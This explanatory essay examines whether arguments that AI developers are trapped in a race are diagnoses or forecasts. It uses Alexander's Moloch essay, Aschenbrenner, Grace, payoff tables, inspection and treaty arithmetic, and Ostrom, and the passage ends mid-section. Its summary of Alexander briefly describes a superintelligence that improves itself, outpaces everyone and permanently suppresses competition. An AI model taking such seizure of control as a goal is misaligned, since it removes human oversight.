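# Diagnosis or Forecast? How to Read Arguments That AI Developers Are Trapped in a Race

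## What is a coordination-failure argument, and why is it called fatalistic?

A coordination-failure argument is an argument that actors who each respond sensibly to their incentives will together produce an outcome none of them wants. Familiar examples are overfished seas, polluted lakes and arms races. In the AI debate, the actors are the companies that build the most capable systems and the governments behind them, especially those of the United States and China. Each may have good reason to fear rushing AI development but rushes anyway, because slowing down alone would give someone else the lead.

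Critics often call such arguments fatalistic because they seem to imply that if every developer would lose too much by stopping, none will stop, and little can be done but wait. Defenders reply that describing a trap includes explaining how it works, and that people who understand it have a better chance of getting out. The two sides are often arguing about the same few sentences, so it matters what those sentences claim. It also matters what critics mean by "fatalistic", since the word covers several complaints that need different answers.

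### Moloch and the AI race

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Meditations on Moloch*, a long essay that the psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2014. Moloch is a god of the ancient Near East to whom, by tradition, worshippers sacrificed children. Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and gave it to the pressures that push competitors into a situation none of them wants. He also calls this situation a multipolar trap, a competition in which any actor that quits on its own loses, though all would gain if all quit. He thinks that picturing the system as a person with intentions makes it easier to see how unlike a person it is.

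The essay gives fourteen examples. One is a lake with a thousand fish farms, which Alexander had used before and calls the core of his objection to libertarianism. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If all thousand owners run one, each makes $700. But an owner who switches his filter off saves $300 and loses only $1 from his own waste, so he makes $999 while his neighbours make $699. The neighbours notice and switch theirs off for the same reason, until nobody earns anything again.

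Alexander finds the same pattern in most of his cases. People are competing for something, and they can get more of it by giving up something else they value. Those who make the trade do well, while those who refuse drop out. In the end everyone has made the sacrifice, so nobody has gained an advantage, and they have all lost what they gave up.

In discussions of AI, the dominant form of the argument is narrower, holding that if we stop, our rivals will not. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, to give its owner a decisive military advantage. He suggests that a lead of one to three years could matter as much as the technological edge that let the US-led coalition destroy the Iraqi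 army in a hundred hours of ground war in 1991, and that even a lead of a few months might be decisive. For that reason he finds the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes AI seriously enough to worry about accidents will also understand that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Each side would be strongly tempted to break any agreement and race ahead, and would know that the other was too. He compares this with climate treaties, whose record he questions even though he considers that problem dramatically easier.

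Aschenbrenner does care about safety. He hopes an alliance of democracies will get far enough ahead to use part of its lead for safety, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment, and will then enforce safety norms on everybody else, much as the United States did with nuclear technology. But he has no faith in restraint that rivals agree on while the race is close.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, who disputes the argument, described its everyday version in an essay for *Time* as some people's worry that if "we" do not sprint forward, someone less responsible will. In April 2026, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, she was still answering people who found the argument too obvious to need defending. They reasoned that AI development must be a race because the companies say they are racing, they are visibly moving fast, and if they stop, the other side will get there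 first.

### The trap as a game

Game theory makes the claim precise enough to check. In this game, two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other has chosen. Higher numbers mean that a developer likes the result more.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

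Suppose that B pauses. A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing, so A does better to race. Now suppose that B races. A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing, so again A does better to race. B faces the same sums. Both race and both end up with 1, when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which racing is best for each side whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. (The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question in separate rooms.)

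Joint racing is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. If one developer pauses while its rival keeps racing, its payoff drops from 1 to 0. Joint restraint is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Ruby and Ravid's *Moloch*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, defines Alexander's demon as a "bad Nash equilibrium". It gives the example of scientists who spend more and more time on grant applications to keep up with each other, until all have lost time and none has more money. Calling an outcome an equilibrium does not mean that it is good, or that it will last if circumstances change.

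The game changes if racing against a pauser brings 2 instead of 5, perhaps because winning the race alone would be dangerous for the winner too. If the other developer races, racing is still better than pausing, because it brings 1 rather than 0. But if the other pauses, pausing is now better, because it brings 3 rather than 2. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can bring down a stag only if every man keeps his post, while any one of them can run off and catch a hare. It has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint racing, and which one the developers reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

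A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma can both end with every developer racing and regretting the outcome, so an observer who saw only the outcome could not tell which game they were playing. In a stag hunt, reassurance may be enough to prevent the race, because a developer that is sure its rival will pause has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help and may even make matters worse, because racing gains a developer 2 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival also races.

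Alexander's essay contains both kinds of trap and does not separate them this way. Early on, he imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it lasts because each expects the others to enforce it. If they all stopped on the same day, nobody would have any reason to start again, so the country is much closer to a stag hunt. In the lake example, by contrast, if all thousand owners ran their filters, each would still make $299 more by switching off.

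### One sentence, read twice

People discussing AI often make claims like this made-up one: "Neither company will pause, because whichever one pauses alone will lose."

The argument that there will be no pause, because a company that paused alone would lose by it, can be read in two ways. On the predictive reading, the argument says that the bad outcome will happen, or very probably will, and the reason given supports that forecast. On the diagnostic reading, it says which features of a situation produce the bad outcome, and so which changes would prevent it. The features in this case are that the company would be pausing alone and that it would lose by doing so. If the companies could pause together and check on each other, or if companies lost less by pausing, the stated reason for racing would weaken or disappear.

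A forecast can be wrong even when the diagnosis is right. Suppose the two companies' governments negotiate a pause with inspections, and it holds. The forecast was wrong, but the diagnosis was, if anything, right, since the inspections removed exactly the condition named in the sentence. Suppose instead that both companies race because their executives think AI is harmless, and that they would have moved just as fast without a competitor. Then the forecast came true, but the diagnosis was mistaken.

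A payoff table shows what two players would choose if they cared only about its numbers. To predict what real companies will do, one must also assume that the numbers are about right, that the companies act on them, and that nobody changes them in time. Roughly speaking, defenders of coordination-failure arguments say they accept the first two assumptions but reject the third.

Aschenbrenner gives both a diagnosis and a forecast in one paragraph. He writes that arms control looks extremely unstable *if the race is tight*, and that breaking out would be too easy. Those remarks are diagnostic, and one could design a treaty to address them by making breakout slow or easy to see. When he adds that the odds of a good-enough agreement are slim, he is forecasting. His advice to get ahead and stay ahead rests on the forecast. Someone who accepted his diagnosis but thought the odds were better might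 put the effort into inspections instead.

What about Alexander himself? People on both sides quote him, and they can.

His remark about education supports the diagnostic reading. He says everybody in the system already follows their own incentives correctly, so it will not change unless the incentives do. This gives reformers a target, and he compares people who redesign institutions to people who level terrain and build canals. He also spends much of the essay asking why the world is not much worse than it is, and finds four restraints on the traps. Spare resources let people do things other than compete. Physical limits stop some races early, since an overseer who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Companies and politicians win partly by giving customers and voters what they want. Finally, people coordinate, which he reduces to making agreements and having some means of enforcing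 them. A mob boss can solve the prisoner's dilemma by promising to shoot any prisoner who talks, and a school can solve a similar problem by punishing cheating, as can a class of students by shunning cheats.

But in the same passage as the canals, he adds that people rebuild the terrain only when they have an incentive to, which is not always. He thinks an observer could predict the shape of a civilisation's institutions from its incentives, much as one can predict a river's course from the terrain. He is more pessimistic about technology, which creates new chances to sacrifice one value for another. It wears away physical limits and could use up the spare resources. Once machines can replace people as workers, companies no longer need to please them. Of the four restraints, only coordination remains, and he expects that our powers of coordination will "not be nearly up to the task". A society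 that opts out will face competitors that have not. He thinks this process will end in one of two ways. One, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a superintelligence that pursues some arbitrary goal and destroys everything else on the way. The other, from the economist Robin Hanson, is an endless contest among software copies of human minds that edit away whatever does not help them compete.

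It is hard to call that only a diagnosis. But Alexander opens the prediction with "Absent an extraordinary effort to divert it", and he spends the last part of the essay pleading for that effort. He hopes for a superintelligence that shares human values. The first such system might improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else far behind, and it could then suppress competition permanently. He calls this ruler a Gardener because, in his terms, the opposite of a trap is a garden. "Only another god can kill Moloch", he writes, adding that the god on humanity's side needs help.

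So Alexander is not a fatalist about the final outcome. But his solution depends on one entity getting well ahead of the rest, and he says himself that humanity would be in terrible trouble if several competing entities were likely to reach superintelligence at once. A developer who believes this has another reason to come first. Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" is a similar idea, with an alliance of states in place of the Gardener. Alexander offers much less to someone who wants the present competitors to slow down together. On a close reading, the essay is mostly a diagnosis. A reader who remembers only where the incentives lead will come away with something closer to a forecast, and it isn't obvious that such a reader has misread him.

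### Three charges of fatalism

Fatalism is the belief that the outcome will be the same whatever anyone does, so effort is pointless. A critic who calls a coordination-failure argument fatalistic may be making any of three charges, and one can be true of an argument when another is false. The logical charge is that the argument implies fatalism. The practical charge is that people who hear the argument give up, whatever it strictly implies. The exculpatory charge is that racers use the argument to excuse themselves.

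Philosophers dealt with the logical charge long before game theory existed. In *On Fate*, written in 44 BC, Cicero reports what the Greeks called the idle argument. If you are fated to recover from this illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is your fate, so there is no point in calling a doctor. The argument got its name because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

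Cicero also gives the reply of Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC who himself believed in fate. Chrysippus accepted that the outcome was settled but denied that it was settled "whether or not" you act. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, this can't be true "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because fate includes both events. Likewise, if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he must also be fated to have an opponent. In the same way, a patient's recovery may be fated only together with the doctor's visit, and a patient who doesn't call the doctor because he believes the outcome is fated may be fated to die.

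The mistake in the idle argument is to infer "this would happen whatever you did" from "this will happen". Likewise, "both companies will race" does not imply "both companies would race whatever anybody did". Even someone who is completely confident in the predictive reading need not be a fatalist. They might be certain that there will be no treaty only because they are certain that nobody will work hard enough for one.

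That answers the logical charge, but Chrysippus showed only that a doctor can be useful even when the outcome is settled, not that the doctor can cure this particular disease. Some diseases have no cure, and we need evidence about the world, not just logic, to determine whether the AI race is like one of them.

The prisoner's dilemma also supports one "whatever you do" claim. While the payoffs stay as they are, B does better by racing whether or not A pauses, so A is right to despair of stopping B by setting a good example. But this applies only to a single move by one player with fixed payoffs. It leaves open what A and B could agree between them and how a government could change the payoffs. In the stag hunt, A's pause alone can give B a reason to pause, provided that B can see it and believes it is real.

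Much of the best testimony on the practical charge comes from Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which collects the reasons that people worried about AI had given her for not trying to slow it. One was that the attempt was futile because you would probably just die a few years later anyway. Another was that an absurd number of people would have to be convinced. Grace noticed that some of those worried about AI had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, and were enthusiastic despite the enormous difficulties. Yet they thought it delusional to try to persuade people not to build the dangerous kind, because that would mean coordinating a lot of people.

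Grace guesses that part of the trouble is a habit of thought in which "any force that isn't zero is taken to be arbitrarily intense". If a delay cannot last forever, people treat it as no delay at all. They dismiss a regulation that would miss some dangerous projects, and they treat any finite cost imposed on dangerous AI as negligible next to the economic incentive to build it. She calls this a weak and possibly unfair guess, but it does describe a mistake people can easily make when they hear a coordination-failure argument. Told that "the incentive favours racing", they may assume the incentive is strong, when the statement only gives its direction.

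To counter this habit, she lists technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics despite their value. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium was killing around 500,000 people a year worldwide. Many countries have largely refrained from cloning humans and genetically modifying babies, to her knowledge without any explicit agreement, although a country that went ahead might have gained an edge. She admits that she made the list quickly, and none of its entries, except perhaps nuclear weapons, offered as much as Aschenbrenner expects from AI. The list therefore cannot show that AI will be held back too, but it does refute the general claim that people always build whatever is to their advantage. Her account of resignation rests on conversations in her own circle, and showing whether gloomy forecasts change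 what people do would take separate evidence.

The exculpatory charge is that the argument excuses the people doing the racing. They could cite Alexander's claim that, under fierce competition, business practices are "set by Moloch" and nobody else has any choice. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post that works through the essay passage by passage, replies that people set those practices. Alexander imagines a sweatshop owner who would like to pay his workers more but would go bankrupt if he did. The blogger suspects that many real owners don't care very much about their workers' safety. If so, there is no coordination problem to solve, because the owners are getting what they prefer.

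The payoff table helps to distinguish honest claims of being trapped from dishonest ones. An executive who says "we race only because they do" is describing a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, her company would race even if its rival paused, to get the payoff of 5. A player in a prisoner's dilemma can still truthfully say that it would accept a deal that bound both sides. An executive who makes either claim should say publicly on what terms she would stop, and take offers seriously. Grace makes the same point about states. If the United States would restrain its AI developers were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to reduce the danger, since it need only propose a mutual slowdown and the United States would agree. A government that claims to be trapped and then ignores such a proposal can no longer use that excuse. Even a truthful claim explains only why racing benefits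 the racer, and the table can't settle whether the racer may impose the risk on everyone else.

### Doubts about the trap itself

The discussion so far has assumed that the trap is real and that the model describes it. Some of Alexander's critics think the bleakness comes from the model's assumptions about people.

The blogger at Nintil objects to Alexander's "apparent assumption of 100% selfish behaviour" and suggests that relaxing it to 95 per cent would change a good deal. He argues that formal models leave out the ties real people have to family and friends. In the country of electric shocks, for example, someone might tell her relatives that the system is senseless. The rules require them to kill her, but they are her family and they think so too. Once they knew that they all agreed, the talk would spread from friend to friend, and in time the system would collapse. He also notes that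 even actual prisoners often cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma.

This works well for the shock country, where the citizens needed only to learn what the others thought, and the dinner conversation tells them. It works less well on a true prisoner's dilemma, as a rough check against the table shows. Suppose each developer gives its own payoff a weight of 95 per cent and its rival's 5 per cent. Racing against a pauser is then worth 4.75 and joint restraint is worth 3, so both still race. The weight on the rival would have to reach 40 per cent before pausing became the better response to a rival that pauses. The table's figures are invented, and the 95 per cent was surely not meant as a measurement, but a little goodwill towards a competitor does not resolve every dilemma. Goodwill towards the billions of people who would share the consequences of an AI disaster might matter more, and the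 table leaves them out.

Nintil's other, stronger reply is that people seldom play a prisoner's dilemma only once, so a player who cheats now can expect punishment later. With the numbers above, a developer that breaks a joint pause gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3). If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the cheater loses 2 in each of them (1 instead of 3). Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the players expect, on average, at least one more round. Lasting restraint is then possible but not certain, because racing in every round is also an equilibrium. Aschenbrenner would object that if being months behind may mean being behind permanently, the winner need not fear punishment in later rounds. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about whether an AI race can be lost permanently.

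Nintil calls the game-theoretical argument for escalation in arms races generally "valid, but not sound", meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises but the premises are false. He points out that nuclear stockpiles have shrunk, that some countries live contentedly without armies, and that we survived the Cold War, which was a massive arms race. Our survival is weak evidence, because nobody would have been left to write the post if the Cold War had killed everyone. The smaller stockpiles are better evidence, because they show rivals moving partway out of an arms race, which a strict predictive reading of the trap would have ruled out.

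The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticizes the concept rather than the psychology. In his dialogue "Meditations on Mot," a character named Carl blames nearly all human suffering on Mot, the Canaanite god of sterility, who stands for the lack of technology. Carl says Mot is why disease and poverty persist and why there are no skyscrapers miles high. His friend Allen objects that no single force is holding technology back, because having little technology is the normal condition and progress is hard. Carl agrees, and asks why the same isn't true of Moloch, who stands for the lack of coordination, since discord is also the normal condition. Saying that a problem persists for lack of coordination may tell us no more than saying that a disease persists for lack of a cure.

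Carl thinks Moloch appeals to people who picture coordination too simply, as if someone with authority only had to tell everyone to stop. He compares coordination to science because it depends on ideas nobody has had yet. One earlier idea, the limited liability company, did as much to spread prosperity as the steam engine, he thinks. Coordination also resembles engineering, since it takes years of building trust, setting standards and patching agreements that go wrong. And like computer security, it has to withstand people who would hijack it, as dictators did when they came to power praising unity. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry but stop using him to explain why the world is as it is. He is even wary of the phrase "coordination failure", because it suggests a line with enough coordination on one side and too little on the other.

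Ngo's objection is different from the charge of fatalism, and may be more awkward for the defenders. They say they are diagnosing a problem, but Ngo argues that "Moloch" is hardly a diagnosis at all. His objection applies less to the payoff table, which contains a definite claim that could be false, that a developer would rather race against a pauser (a payoff of 5) than join it in pausing (3). That claim gives people something to check and possibly something to change, while "It's a coordination problem" gives them neither on its own.

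## Does naming the trap show how to break it?

Defenders of coordination-failure arguments answer the charge of fatalism by saying that these arguments identify what to change. They reason that the bad outcome follows from conditions these arguments state: each developer chooses alone, neither can hold the other to a promise, and a developer whose rival pauses does better by racing than by pausing too. They add that somebody could change at least one of these conditions.

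Showing that certain conditions produce a race does not show that the race would stop without them. Changing a payoff might lead to the same outcome, or to one only a little better. So each proposed change needs to be checked separately, by working out the new payoff table and what the players would then do.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made an early attempt at this while all three were at OpenAI. They worried that companies racing to be first would spend too little on safety. They asked what would make a company more willing to cooperate, meaning to keep up that spending on the understanding that others would too, and drew five factors from a general payoff table. One is trust, a company's confidence that the others will cooperate. The other four are the payoffs. Cooperation becomes more attractive if the payoff is higher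 for mutual cooperation (3 in the AI race table) or for cooperating alone (0), or if it is lower for exploiting a cooperator (5) or for mutual defection (1).

The factors are not interchangeable. Let p be the chance that the rival pauses. Pausing then yields 3p on average, while racing yields 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1. Since 3p is always less than 4p + 1, no amount of trust makes pausing the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, racing against a pauser yields only 2, so racing yields p + 1 on average, and pausing is better when p is above one half.

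The paper's authors also state which reading they intend. They describe it as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions", and they think it "far from a foregone conclusion" that such problems will arise or last. They concede that being first may bring no great advantage in AI, in which case much of the pressure disappears. They recommend correcting mistaken beliefs, doing research jointly, opening development to scrutiny and rewarding high standards. They say which factors each recommendation would improve but not by how much, and for some factors the outcome depends entirely on the amount.

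### Making racing cost more

Suppose an inspector detects racing with probability q and fines the racer F, so the expected fine for racing is qF. If the rival pauses, racing brings 5 − qF and pausing brings 3, so pausing is better once qF exceeds 2. If the rival races, racing brings 1 − qF and pausing brings 0, so pausing is better once qF exceeds 1. An expected fine above 2 therefore makes pausing better whatever the rival does, which removes the dilemma. A fine of 10 achieves this if the inspector catches more than one racer in five. A fine of 4 requires catching more than half, and a fine of 2 or less is too small even if the inspector catches every racer.

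Between 1 and 2 something odd happens. Here is the table when qF is 1.5.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 3.5 |
| **A races** | A gets 3.5, B gets 0 | A gets −0.5, B gets −0.5 |

Each developer now wants to race if the other pauses and pause if the other races. Joint racing is no longer an equilibrium, which is progress, but neither is joint restraint. Leaving aside equilibria in which the players choose at random, there are two, each with one developer racing while the other pauses. Both would rather be the one racing, so a developer gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what.

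In this game, trusting the rival to pause gives a developer less reason to pause itself. If p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 3p and racing is worth 4p − 0.5, so a developer should pause only if it thinks the rival is *less* than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in their footnotes, where they call such cases anti-coordination games. A campaign to build confidence between AI developers could therefore do harm if it were combined with a middling fine.

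If qF is below 1, both developers still race and just end up worse off. If qF is 0.5, each gets 0.5 instead of 1.

Inspectors can also wrongly fine a developer that is pausing. If they do so with probability x, the condition for a full solution becomes (q − x)F > 2, because a fine deters racing only to the extent that racing makes the fine more likely. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, the political economist Elinor Ostrom (1990) worked through an example with two herders who share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their herds and 0 if neither does. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other gets −1. An authority that never errs can solve this with a fine of 2. But if it judges correctly only 70 per cent of the time, missing three overgrazers in ten and fining three innocent herders in ten, both herders overgraze and each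 ends up with −1.4, which is worse than the 0 they would get with no authority. The fine works only if the authority is right more than 75 per cent of the time.

Fines and liability restrain some real races. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which also gain by being early, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and the market make established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. They see two difficulties in applying this to AI. Regulators and other outsiders can't yet measure well how dangerous a system is, which lowers q and raises x. A company also can't pay more than it owns, which limits F to an amount that may be far less than the damage from a catastrophe.

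### Catching a cheat in time

The second lever needs no fine, because in a repeated game the rival punishes cheating. The earlier sum for repeated play assumed that the rival responds in the next round. Suppose instead that it notices cheating only after k rounds, and then races in every round after that.

Whether a player gains by cheating depends on how much the later rounds matter. Game theorists express this with a discount factor, δ, which is the value of a payoff in the next round as a fraction of the same payoff now. A player might discount the future out of impatience, but in a race the more important reason is that there may be no next round, and δ can stand for the chance that there is one. For example, the laboratory race that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces from earlier work by Domingos and Han lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, it ends after each round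 with probability 0.2, so the chance of another round is 0.8.

A payoff of 1 in every round for ever is worth 1 + δ + δ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). The first k rounds contribute (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ) of that, and all the later ones contribute δᵏ/(1 − δ). An honest developer gets 3 throughout. A cheat gets 5 for k rounds and 1 afterwards. Leaving out the common factor 1/(1 − δ), honesty is at least as good if

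3 ≥ 5(1 − δᵏ) + 1 × δᵏ

The right-hand side equals 5 − 4δᵏ, so the condition is δᵏ ≥ 0.5. This means δ must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one round, 0.79 if it takes three, and 0.89 if it takes six. With a 0.8 chance of another round, restraint can survive three rounds of unseen cheating but not four.

If a round lasts three months and inspectors need nine months to uncover a secret project, restraint holds only when the chance of the race ending in any given quarter is at most about 21 per cent. Faster inspection makes this condition easier to meet, as does anything that makes a sudden, final victory less likely.

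The formula assumes that when the honest developer responds, it can get back to an even race. Aschenbrenner worries that by then it will have lost. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this problem in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, two countries have agreed to pause, with the leader six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader must find out before the follower catches up.

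In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both show restraint and 1 if they race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond, but only 1 if it is caught in time. Cheating therefore stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 0.7 out of 2.2, or about 32 per cent. (With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 50 per cent.) That 32 per cent is encouragingly low, but at that level a country that cheated anyway would still have a 68 per cent chance of not being caught in time. Reaching the threshold removes the motive to cheat but offers little protection against a government that cheats for some other reason or miscalculates.

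Monitoring also costs money, and neither country will pay more for it than restraint is worth to it. At the start of the pause, the required monitoring uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains. The cost then rises because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could catch up faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months after two years. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive to support the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day. By comparison, an AI Futures Project proposal that Gan discusses has the United States and China pausing for five years.

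These dates depend on payoffs that Gan made up for illustration, and on treating a temporary lead as valuable in itself. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the dates. Gan also points out that mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough, as it does in the simpler repeated game.

### Signing only if the other signs

A developer that pauses first risks getting 0. A treaty can remove that risk if it takes effect only once both have signed.

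| | B signs | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A signs** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
| **A refuses** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B refuses, the treaty is void, both race, and A is no worse off for having signed. If B signs, A gains 2 by signing too. Signing therefore never hurts a developer and sometimes helps it, even if it thinks very badly of its rival. Mutual refusal is still an equilibrium, since neither developer gains by being the only one to sign, but it is a weak one because neither loses by it either.

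The payoff of 3 in the corner depends, however, on both signatories actually pausing. Once the treaty is in force, each faces the original table again and could get 5 by cheating. Ostrom includes such a contract among her herding games and explains that "binding" in game theory means that an outside party enforces the contract without fail. The herders pay for that enforcement, and the contract is worth having as long as each herder's share is less than the gain from cooperating. In the AI table, each signatory's share would have to be less than 2.

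So the treaty still needs either a large enough expected fine or quick enough detection. But it does provide a safe way to start, because an executive who says "we would stop if they did" can sign it without having to trust others to follow.

Enforcement also seems to matter in practice. Askell and colleagues compare two American self-regulation schemes, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. Experts generally rate the nuclear scheme as more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor it and impose serious sanctions.

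### Levers in a race with a finishing line

Many people think the AI race has a finishing line, which the payoff table lacks. The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors have built a family of models that include one. The first, *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), has developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. A developer can work safely at speed 1, which lowers its payoff, or skip the precautions and move at a higher speed s. A developer that always skips them loses everything with probability r. The simulated developers tend to copy whichever strategy is earning more.

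In a short race, the prize is far larger than anything a developer earns along the way. Two reckless developers reach it s times as fast as two careful ones, but each keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − r. Both would do better to be careful if s(1 − r) is less than 1. If recklessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, this holds when r is above one third. But a reckless developer wins the whole prize against a careful one and half against another reckless one, while a careful developer wins half against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one. Added across both kinds of opponent, recklessness wins three times as much before speed and risk are counted. It therefore spreads unless 3s(1 − r) is below 1, which with the same 1.5-fold speed-up requires r to be above about 78 per cent.

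The paper's "dilemma zone" runs from one third to 78 per cent. In that range, the developers would all gain from caution but end up reckless anyway. Above it, the danger is enough to make them cautious without a regulator. Below it, they are collectively better off taking the risk, and regulation only holds them back. But that last conclusion is based only on the developers' own winnings. If the public shares in the disaster, caution could be the better policy at much lower values of r.

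Penalties and retaliation both work poorly in the short race. In this model, a developer caught skipping precautions forfeits its earnings for that round. The results hardly change even if it forfeits its earnings for every later round too, because it can still win the prize. In the terms used above, F is too small. The model also includes a strategy that starts out careful and then copies the rival's last move, which is known for sustaining cooperation in repeated games. Against a reckless rival, its one careful round loses it the whole prize. This is a simple version of Aschenbrenner's objection, and it holds within the model. In long races, where the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, detection becomes the decisive factor.

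Sanctions that slow developers down do better. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models careful developers that slow a reckless rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to collaborate with it. Punishing also slows the punisher. Punishers can still have an advantage over reckless developers even when punishing slows both equally, and if the penalty is heavy enough to bring both to a standstill, they have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. But punishment that slows the rival a lot and the punisher only a little also suppresses risk-taking where the risk is low and developers would be better off taking it. Rewarding careful rivals avoids that side effect, but it usually reduces recklessness less in the dilemma zone.

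Regulators seldom know in advance how risky a new technology is, so they can't easily confine punishment to the dilemma zone. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents the third model, which avoids this problem by letting developers choose whether to offer a commitment to safety. The commitment binds only if both agree, and only those who break it are punished. A developer that would rather take risks openly can decline. In short races, this produced the outcome the authors wanted at every level of risk, whether the other developer or an outside institution did the punishing. At intermediate risks, in the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful strategy was to work safely with a partner that had committed, punish it for cheating, and skip precautions when the other side would not commit.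 Like the treaty that takes effect only if both sides sign, this works because the willing party never exposes itself to the unwilling one. At higher risks, the developers that did best always worked safely and made no commitment. When punishment was inefficient, though, some developers committed to safety and then cheated.

These simulations model a hundred imaginary developers who learn by imitation, whereas the real race has a handful of leading companies and may be run only once. They are no guide to how likely a treaty is, but they do show that "it's a race" is too general a diagnosis to act on, because a measure that works in a long race can be nearly useless in a short one.

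### Fixed in the model, fixed in the world

This arithmetic depends on the second premise, that somebody can change the conditions. Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether people can do so in communities that share pastures, fisheries and water. She thought models like the prisoner's dilemma captured something important about such places. But she considered them dangerous when people used them as metaphors to set policy, because the constraints that a theorist holds fixed for analysis are then "taken on faith as being fixed in empirical settings", unless an outside authority steps in. Many fishermen and herders can change the constraints they face, unlike the prisoners in the story, who can't change the district attorney's terms because they are in jail.

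In her later essay *Reformulating the commons*, Ostrom listed some assumptions of the standard theory of a shared resource. Users act independently, do not communicate, and make no effort to change the rule that lets anyone in. Theorists adopted these assumptions to make the model solvable, not because they had found that people behave this way. AI executives and ministers can talk to one another, draft terms or lobby for a law.

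However, only some of the communities she studied escaped their traps, and she argued that the ability to escape varies from one situation to the next. Her herders also have advantages that AI developers lack. They use the same meadow year after year, so they know roughly how many animals it can support, and they can see what their neighbours are doing. Nobody knows how much AI capability is safe, and training runs are harder to observe than grazing animals. She described getting institutions right as difficult, slow and full of conflict, which is a problem if there is limited time to reach agreements. Her warning shows that a constraint may be changeable even if a model holds it fixed, but it doesn't establish whether anyone can change it in the case of AI, or who would do so.

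### What this does to the charge of fatalism

The same table that yields a race when qF is 0 yields joint restraint when qF is 3, so anyone who accepts the reasoning in the first case has to accept it in the second. The logical charge, that the argument implies nothing anyone does will matter, is therefore wrong. A critic can still say that no one will ever get qF above 2, but that is a forecast about politics that the table neither contains nor supports.

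The argument so far doesn't answer the practical objection. People who hear that the race is a trap may give up before they learn about discount factors, and those who do learn what could break the trap may find the required numbers discouraging.

The defence partly answers the charge that the trap argument excuses developers, because a developer facing the payoffs in the table would lose nothing by accepting the conditional treaty. A developer that refuses either doubts that the treaty would be enforced or prefers racing to a joint pause, and if it prefers racing, it was never in the trap it described.

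## What if the trap has been misidentified?

Someone who notices a trap but misidentifies the game will choose the wrong remedy. Reassurance can be enough to stop a race in a stag hunt, but stopping one in a prisoner's dilemma requires enforcement. If both developers think AI is fairly safe, they want to race, and only evidence of danger would change that.

Two rivals can even be in different games over the same weapon. A philosophy teacher showed this with nuclear arms in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a country that gets it first can take 2 from its rival. If only one country builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each spends 1 and gains nothing. Each country does better by building, whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

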